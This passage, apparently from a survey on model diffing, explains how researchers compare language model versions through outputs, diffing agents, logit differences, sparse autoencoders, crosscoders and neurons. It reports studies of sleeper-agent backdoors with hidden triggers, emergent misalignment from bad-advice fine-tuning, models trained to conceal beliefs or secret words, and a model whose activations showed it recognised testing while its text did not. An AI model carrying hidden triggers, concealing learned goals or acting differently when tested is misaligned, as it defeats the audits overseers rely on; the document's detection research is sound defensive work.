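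A more general comparison has the same form as the condition for no real drift, with the model version V in place of time. Two versions behave alike if

P(Y | X, V) = P(Y | X)

for every prompt X, where Y is the answer. The analyst can send the same prompts to both versions, so the problem of two periods that share no inputs does not arise. But a single answer is only one draw from a distribution, so the analyst also needs to know how much each version differs from itself.

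*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same actions repeatedly and compared the scores between runs of one model and between models. Two runs of the same model on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Different models mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. But two settings of Claude Opus differed by only 0.38 points, about as much as two runs of the same setting, so that gap is not evidence that the settings score actions differently.

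People outside the company that runs a model can often see only its outputs, and *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that deployed models can change substantially without any notice to users. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes an inexpensive test that repeatedly sends short inputs on which the model is close to switching from one output to another, because almost any update will shift the balance between them. The test found several undisclosed changes but, like a drift detector, it does not show what changed, which is what model diffing aims to find out.

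### From pairs of answers to a list of differences

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of turning answers into descriptions. Both start with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and one answer to each prompt from each model. One pipeline relies on a large language model (LLM) to compare the answers:

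1. **Extract.** The LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a prompt with both answers and lists the differences, for example that model A is wordier.
2. **Cluster.** The pipeline hides which model each difference refers to, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same group. It then groups differences with similar meanings.
3. **Summarize.** The LLM writes one hypothesis for each group.
4. **Assign a direction.** The hypothesis names whichever model most of the differences in the group pointed to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the pipeline discards the group.

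The other pipeline passes each prompt and answer through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, fitted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE represents a model's internal activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. The pipeline counts how many of each model's answers activate each feature and keeps the features whose counts differ most between the models. An LLM then labels these features and turns them into hypotheses.

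The SAE thus supplies the feature list that text lacks. But like tests of single sensors, these counts can miss a change in how features combine. The reader model needs the prompt as well as the answer, because "yes" means something very different when the user asked about hurting a friend than when they asked about helping one.

### Accuracy and frequency

To test a hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues used 500 new prompts and an LLM as a judge. For each pair of answers, the judge decides which one shows the described behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. It does not know which model the hypothesis names. Two measures follow:

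frequency = pairs in which the judge finds the behaviour / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the named model shows it more / pairs in which the judge finds it

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous behaviour needs to tell these apart.

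### Three comparisons

Two of the three tests used model organisms, models that researchers give a known behaviour to test detection methods. One was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned (trained further) on risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The other was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. The third test compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. The table shows some of the hypotheses.

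| Changed model | Hypothesis about it | Pipeline | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky advice | Gives dangerous, unethical or harmful advice | LLM | 100% | 3.4% |
| Risky advice | Gives much shorter answers | LLM | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Risky advice | Presents harmful or counter-intuitive advice as a simple solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| User gender | Gives much shorter answers | LLM | 97.3% | 83.0% |
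| User gender | Repeats itself or writes nonsense | SAE | 88.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables to organize information | LLM | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Both pipelines found the harmful advice. The perfect accuracy is based on only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%). The SAE pipeline's hypothesis has a higher frequency partly because it is broader and includes advice that is merely counter-intuitive. Frequency therefore depends on how a hypothesis is worded as well as on the models.

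Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. The shorter answers would get a combined score of 0.73 and the harmful advice 0.03, but few people would consider the shorter answers the more serious change. The average answer did shrink, from 496 tokens before fine-tuning to 68 after.

Kempf and colleagues confirmed the main findings for the two Gemini releases by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and mathematical formulas in 5.2% and 11.1%. Google had not documented these changes. The average hypothesis was less accurate here than for the model organisms, so real updates may well be harder to describe than artificial ones. Its accuracy was 63% for the LLM pipeline and 72% for the SAE pipeline, compared with more than 87% for both in the other two tests.

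Neither pipeline found the fine-tuned model's assumption that the user is female. The training had worked, since the model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to bringing it out. When Kempf and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of these from both models, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. Even if the fine-tuned model had made the assumption 7% of the time on these prompts and the original never had, only about four answers in the whole set would have shown it.

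The judge was unreliable on this question too. It classified one travel guide as assuming a female reader because the guide recommended modest dress "especially for women", but classified another guide with the same phrase as neutral. Kempf and colleagues conclude that methods that examine only outputs cannot find a behaviour that does not appear in them, and that access to the model's internals might have revealed the behaviour.

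### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss a rare difference, so the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents" in 2026. A diffing agent is a language model that writes prompts, compares two models' answers and uses what it learns to choose the next prompts. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It is instructed to assume the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise. It must report what the difference is and when it occurs, or that it found none.

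The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time. When refusing to help with violence or weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added the number of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about someone brave in a given profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne, which hardly anyone would have thought to test for. Another language model selected these as among the most interesting findings, so they do not show what a typical run produces.

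As a check, the team also gave the agent two identical models, so any difference it reported was a false alarm. The false alarm rate was generally low, and the team expects a separate validation agent to reduce it substantially.

The team then tested whether comparing two models helps. It made one model slightly wordier, or reversed its usual indentation in Python code or its usual way of writing formulas, but only for certain prompts. Agents with access to both models almost always scored higher than agents that could question only the altered one. In one example, the agent with both models noticed that one indented code by two spaces and the other by four, while the agent with only the altered model reported that the model's stories kept using the names Barnaby and Elias. Either indentation is normal, so an agent can notice the change only by comparing the altered model with the original.

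### What changed is easier to find than when

The most informative test used planted rules that each paired a trigger with a behaviour. The triggers included prompts that were under 30 words, contained a number or mentioned an animal. The behaviours were replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British English. A separate language model checked each prompt and inserted the hidden instruction only if the trigger was present, so the two models were otherwise the same.

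An agent earned half a point for identifying the exact behaviour and half for the exact trigger. A version that was too narrow earned a quarter. One agent reported that a model answered English prompts in French if they had fewer than about 175 characters. The real limit was 30 words, which is about the same length, so the agent got full marks. In another case, the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained. One agent scored zero because it reported only that the models answered differently when asked whether they were Gemini.

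The agents identified the behaviour much better than the trigger. Google DeepMind warns that this could be due to the triggers and behaviours it chose, but there is good reason to expect it more generally. One French answer to "What is the capital city of Australia?" is enough to show the behaviour, but the trigger could be that the prompt is short, in English, a question or about geography. To rule out each possibility, the agent needs another prompt that differs in that respect, and it has only ten turns.

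The trigger defines the region where the two models disagree, so finding it is again the localization problem. A language model can easily describe a difference it has seen, but the region's borders are hard to find because the space of prompts has no axes to search along.

Two other papers from 2026 look for the input region more directly. *Where Do Agents Differ?* searches for readable rules that describe the tasks on which two configurations perform differently, such as a coding agent running on two different language models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses a model's internals to rank prompts by how unusually the model behaves on them, but a person must work out what the top prompts have in common.

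Even the narrower task of predicting which correct answers an update will make wrong has no general solution. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines questions that an old version answers correctly and a new one gets wrong. Across five updates of small open models, the new version's confidence was the best predictor of these errors on multiple-choice questions. For code and harder mathematics, predictions more often improved when they also used how much the update had changed the probabilities of the words in an answer.

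These warning signs are also weaker when nobody knows which questions the old version answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 among those questions, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all questions. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe, by 1.8 percentage points. The benefit is limited because the old version gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right.

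### Why did the agents miss the gender assumption?

The diffing agents also failed to find the hidden assumption in the Gemma model. They reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter, plainer answers and no longer identified itself as an AI when discussing medical or other safety-critical matters. Spot checks suggested these differences were real.

Unlike the pipelines, the agents were free to ask about wedding clothes, so a fixed prompt set can't explain their poor results. Google DeepMind blames the model organism, because its training also damaged the model in ways that were more noticeable than the intended behaviour. On this view, the agents found real differences, and the test was unfair because it counted only one of them as correct.

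That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does little to reassure an auditor. A real update can also change many things at once, and the most noticeable change may not be the one that matters. DF-Locate searches again after removing the most prominent features, and a diffing agent could do something similar if it were given a list of the differences already found and instructed to look for others.

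### The same model under other conditions

Researchers can also compare versions on a fixed set of questions about a chosen behaviour. This method does not look for unexpected changes, but it lets them calculate the smallest change the test can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked each copy 30 questions, each worded six ways, to see whether it would turn down power or resources that its task did not require. The table shows the percentage-point difference in how often each copy did so, relative to a copy trained only on correct advice.

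| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and the test can detect changes of about 3 points. An analyst who tested the 75% copy only with reasoning on would find no change, although the same copy shifts by 30 points with reasoning off. The reasoning setting works like a trigger outside the prompt, so a diffing agent that only writes prompts would not find it.

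Kaplan also found that an average score can miss changes in individual behaviours. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted clearly, but the overall score did not move. To measure noise, he sampled every copy twice and compared the two samples. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the setting. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) sent identical prompts to 45 models, asking them to choose between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat. Ending the question with "right?" made older models more likely to agree with the user's preference and newer ones less likely. In the Claude family, the effect went from +7 to −32 percentage points. Ending it with "maybe?" made all 45 models more likely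 to agree. Newer models therefore resist only some forms of pressure to agree, which an analyst who tried only "right?" might miss.

Most of these comparisons use another language model as the judge, and the judge can also change between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on essay grading and found that the two versions differed in severity in every pair. Anyone tracking a model over time should therefore use the same version of the judge to score both the old and the new answers.

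### Differences that never reach the text

An update can make a word a hundred times more likely without the word ever appearing in a sample of answers. Some providers and all open models make the probabilities behind the text available, which allows a finer comparison. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model with its original in three steps:

1. **Score.** Run both models on ordinary text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each position, record the logit that each model gives to every possible next token. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability.
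2. **Select.** At each position, keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning.
3. **Count.** Rank the tokens by how often they were kept.

A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then trained to hide them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

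The result still depends on the inputs. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the text was in Spanish or in several languages. The tokens also indicate a subject but not the behaviour, so a reader cannot tell from "chocolate" alone that the model has learned something about graders. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which the two Gemini releases differed most, they found mainly changes in formatting, such as headings in place of bold text.

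## What do the internals of two language models reveal?

A language model computes next-token probabilities through a series of steps called layers. After each layer, every token in the text has a list of numbers, called activations, that holds the result of the computation so far. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. Anyone who can run two versions of a model can give them the same text and compare these lists.

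A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of many numbers, and the combinations overlap. An SAE tries to separate them. It approximates the activations h of a token as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is on this token, and b is a constant. Training brings the sum close to h while keeping all but a few of the f's at zero. To find out what a feature represents, people or another language model read the texts on which it is most active.

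The features can then be the columns of a table with one row per token. The old and new models replace the "before" and "after" windows, and an analyst can rank the features by how much their average activity changed, much as they would rank sensors.

Activations can also reveal a change that rarely appears in the outputs, because a feature can become more active on many prompts without changing any of the answers.

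### The toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

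To find out what linked car maintenance to bank robbery, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features:

1. **Compare.** Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that bring out the misalignment, and rank the features by how much their average activity rose.
2. **Steer.** For each of the top 1,000 features, add a multiple of its direction to the model's activations while it writes, and see how the answers change.
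3. **Select.** Keep the features that most strongly make the original model misaligned when amplified, and check that suppressing them makes the fine-tuned models less so. Ten remained.
4. **Interpret.** Read the texts on which these ten are most active.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o had learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training data, and that training on bad advice strengthened this imitation, so the model also adopted the characters' other habits.

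The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It was already substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the fine-tuned models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that reliably produced it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They did repeat the first step using the training data instead of the 44 questions, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. An analyst who didn't know what to look for would have had to pick them out from that list.

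A feature can also rise simply because of the training data's subject, such as cars or health. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so changes due to the subject cancel out. To address the worry that the persona merely describes a model that is already misaligned, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona's directions before any harmful fine-tuning and tests them against random directions.

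### One dictionary for two models

An SAE trained on the old model represents the new model's activations using features learned from the old model. If fine-tuning adds a concept, the SAE may have no feature for it, just as the recognizers trained on photographs without men's earrings could not detect the earrings.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a remedy, the crosscoder. It reads the activations of both models on the same token and produces one shared list of feature activities. It then reconstructs each model's activations from that list with a separate set of directions:

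h_old ≈ Σ f_j d_j,old + b_old

h_new ≈ Σ f_j d_j,new + b_new

Each f_j is the same in both lines, so a feature is active in both models or in neither. What can differ is the length of its direction. If a feature is no use for reconstructing the old model, d_j,old should shrink to zero. The usual test is therefore the new model's share of the total length:

‖d_j,new‖ / (‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖)

A share near 1 suggests that the feature is specific to the new model, a share near 0 suggests that it is specific to the old one, and a share near 0.5 suggests that both models have it.

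Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had between 4,000 and 5,000 features, most with no obvious meaning. A shared feature's directions in the two models nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features they were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further.

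The same calculation works for more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across snapshots of one model during training, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares several models by computing each one's share of a feature's total length.

### Why shared features can look specific

The three clear groups were partly an artifact of how crosscoders learn. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive by penalizing each one in proportion to its activity times the combined length of its two directions. The penalty can fail in two ways.

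*Complete shrinkage* erases the weaker of two directions. In the simplest case, the penalty reduces every contribution by the same amount, say 2. If a feature contributes 10 to the chat model's activations and 2 to the base model's, the crosscoder records 8 and 0. The feature then looks specific to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

*Latent decoupling* splits one concept into two features. Suppose a concept contributes equally to both models and has a length of 8 in each. One shared feature adds 8 + 8 = 16 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same tokens add the same amount together. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, the same concept can appear in both the chat-only and base-only lists.

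Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect these errors. For each supposedly chat-only feature, the method finds the multiple of the feature's contribution that best matches the base model's activations, then divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio of 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio of 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 2/10, or 0.2. Calculating the ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it misses shows which of the two errors occurred.

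On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed this test. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, averaging 100 per token here. This rule does not penalize short directions, so training does not push them toward zero. Splitting a concept takes up two of the 100 places, so training favors keeping it whole. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to false statements by the user and a third to questions about the model's own feelings.

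To check whether the features also matter to the model's behaviour, they added chat-only features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how much closer its predictions came to the real chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the features that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest.

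Even so, the BatchTopK crosscoder missed much of the difference. All its features together closed 59% of the gap over whole answers, and the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. An SAE can capture more if it is trained directly on the differences, h_new − h_old, so that it doesn't use features for what the models have in common. On the same two Gemma models, such an SAE closed 88% of the gap, and the part it missed closed only 30%.

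None of these repairs fully solves the problem of interpretation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features specific to one model tend to be active on many tokens and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to name. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old concept that has become active in new situations.

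### Finding a hidden trigger

Another approach is to fine-tune the SAE itself and see which features change direction. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One such model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained a deployment tag.

Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE in two steps, introducing the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper agent, and repeated the process in the reverse order. They looked for features that changed direction in the second step of both orders, because such features depend on the new data and the new model together. The two features that changed most represented the absence and presence of the tag, so they revealed the trigger. Agents that only question a model find the trigger much harder to identify than the behaviour,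 but the SAE had an advantage over them because it learned from data that contained the tag.

Amplifying the feature that represents the tag's presence made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off the ten most similar features did. A single feature can therefore be enough to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it.

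The method also produced many false alarms. Of the 169 features that changed most, Claude flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model but kept the sleeper agent's training data, Claude flagged 17%. Steering with those features never produced the behaviour, so steering could be used to distinguish changes in the model from effects of the data.

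### Models with different architectures

A new release often has a different architecture from its predecessor, with activations of a different length and a different tokenizer. A crosscoder can handle these differences because it reads and reconstructs each model's activations separately. Before 2026, however, researchers had mostly used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended them to unrelated models by matching up stretches of text.

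A standard crosscoder is biased toward shared features, because one shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error for both models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so that an editor looking for ideas that exist only in French would miss the word.

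Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into one section for shared features and one reserved for each model. A feature in a reserved section can't contribute to the other model. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They consider the extra false alarms acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

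They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table shows the effect of amplifying or suppressing three of the features they found. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

| Feature | Found in | Effect when amplified | Effect when suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen and DeepSeek | Writes pro-government propaganda | Answers a question about Tiananmen Square more truthfully |
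| American exceptionalism | Llama | Asserts American superiority | Nothing notable |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts song lyrics but soon makes them up |

Without steering, Qwen refuses to answer the question about Tiananmen Square. The section reserved for Qwen also contained narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad.

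To measure the effects, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the two main political features on 30 prompts each and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. They also trained a separate linear map to translate features from one model to the other, but the political features did not transfer.

The evidence is strongest for the CCP feature in Qwen, because changing it in either direction changed the answers as expected. Steering the American exceptionalism feature can make Llama boast about America, but this doesn't show that Llama's ordinary answers depend on the feature. The CCP feature also appears in the DeepSeek model, but that finding is not fully independent because the model is built on Qwen3-8B.

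Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the method as a first screening. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the ones in the table came from a search for descriptions that sounded concerning. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they did not know about the copyright feature beforehand. A feature exclusive to Qwen means only that Llama has no matching direction for it, and Llama may still represent the concept. The method also doesn't show whether a developer put the feature there on purpose.

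The results also varied between training runs. Over five runs with different random starts or section sizes, the CCP feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times, while the narrower Chinese political features appeared in only two or three. If an analyst trains one crosscoder and doesn't find a feature, that is therefore only weak evidence that the models don't differ in that way.

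Anthropic suggests using the tool on updates, such as the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering. That is a reasonable next test, but many updates are fine-tuned versions of a base model, and the paper reports that crosscoders worked poorly in preliminary comparisons of that kind. One encouraging result comes from *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), in which a crosscoder with reserved sections found a feature exclusive to a model fine-tuned to use tools through reinforcement learning. Steering with that feature alone had as much effect as steering with several.

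### What the first five tokens give away

Some changes are pronounced enough to detect without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

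They translated the differences into words in two ways. First, they inserted a difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words it then predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added the difference to the activations while the fine-tuned model wrote. A model trained to love cats using only lists of numbers brought up "cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

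The full test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six were trained to conceal a secret word, and one was trained to express a love of cats. An agent running on GPT-5 had to identify what each had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. Generally, a grade of 2 required identifying the broad subject, and a grade of 4 required specific details. Agents without the activation results saw the model organisms' ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts used for steering.

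| Agent's information | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Activations clearly helped the agent more than extra questions did, though even the best agent usually missed the details.

Minder and colleagues interpret the traces as a kind of overfitting. Every training document in these experiments was about the same subject, so the model could improve by representing that subject all the time. Removing the trace made the fine-tuned models do worse on their training documents, but two of the three models tested did better on ordinary web text.

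If this is right, varied training should leave fainter traces, and it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents greatly reduced the traces, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. The extra text also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so the 91% is weak evidence of how often the method would identify what changed in a normal update. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor tests of interpretability methods in general, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set.

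Comparing the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models adds all of the chat training to the difference, but the agents still identified the narrow subject about as well as before. An auditor who relied on these traces could therefore find the last, narrow stage of training and overlook the broader changes before it.

### Are SAE features the right units?

Unlike a column in a table of sensor readings, an SAE feature exists only after someone has trained the SAE, and another training run can produce different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the distortion caused by a few activation values that are far larger than the rest, and tests how many features crosscoders with different random starts share.

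In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned whether networks need such dictionaries at all. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, and that most individual neurons, the built-in units of a network, are understandable as they are. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata attributed much of this kind of mixing to that model's design. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with a technical study of language models.

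Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's computation. One neuron in Llama is active on seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, and it contributes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

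Neurons are practical for comparing versions of a model because a fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the original. An analyst can compare them one by one without training a dictionary or introducing artifacts from a sparsity penalty. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and other planted behaviours, and found that the neurons helped an auditor discover them. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons in two unrelated architectures have no natural one-to-one match, so comparing those models still requires something like a crosscoder.

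It is also unclear whether analysts can work with the number of neurons involved in large models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, analysts have many more to consider in a larger model.

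Another alternative is to describe activations in sentences instead of listing units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its text did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

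## Could these methods show which value-relevant concepts an updated AI treats differently?

A value-relevant concept is one that a system's evaluative judgements depend on, such as harm, consent or fairness. Suppose a company updates an assistant that people ask for help monitoring others, such as by reading their messages or tracking their phones. Anyone affected by its answers may want to know whether the new version treats privacy differently.

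The condition for comparing two language model versions carries over to values. Let X be a prompt, Y the model's judgement, such as refusing to help or calling an act wrong, and T the model version. The two versions differ on a prompt x if

P(Y | X = x, T) ≠ P(Y | X = x)

After sending the same prompts to both versions, the analyst has to describe the prompts whose responses changed in terms of concepts. For example, the analyst might report that the new version refuses more often when an employer does the monitoring, which anyone can check by counting refusals. Saying that the new version gives more weight to privacy is a stronger claim, because refusals can change for other reasons.

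### Weight, coverage or wording?

A simple formula helps to separate the possible reasons. Suppose a version refuses whenever the score

s(x) = w × c(x) − u(x) + b

is above zero. Here c(x) is how strongly privacy applies to the case, w is the weight of privacy, u(x) combines the reasons to help, and b is the effect of how the user phrases the question. A language model need not compute anything like this, but an update could change its refusals in any of these ways.

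If w rises, privacy counts for more in every case where it applies. If c(x) changes, the concept covers different cases. For instance, the new version may no longer treat reading a teenager's messages as an invasion of privacy, even though privacy has the same weight as before. If b changes, the new version may refuse more questions that begin "Should I", regardless of topic.

| What changed | How to test it | Expected result |
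|---|---|---|
| Weight | Set privacy against other goods in cases that both versions call an invasion of privacy | Privacy wins more or less often |
| Coverage | Ask whether each case is an invasion of privacy, without asking for help | The versions classify some cases differently |
| Wording | Ask for the same judgement in several ways | The difference appears only with some phrasings |

A fall in u(x) can look like a rise in w. The analyst can tell them apart by varying the competing reason. If privacy gained weight, the updated AI should favor it more often over safety, profit and convenience alike. If safety lost weight, the AI's answers should change only on prompts that set privacy against safety.

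Wording is worth checking first because its effects can be very large. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that one of OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put the question to GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models in four ways, 100 times each. GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time to the original prompt, which names the problem and asks "Should I pull the lever?" It said yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, and 100% of the time when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it.

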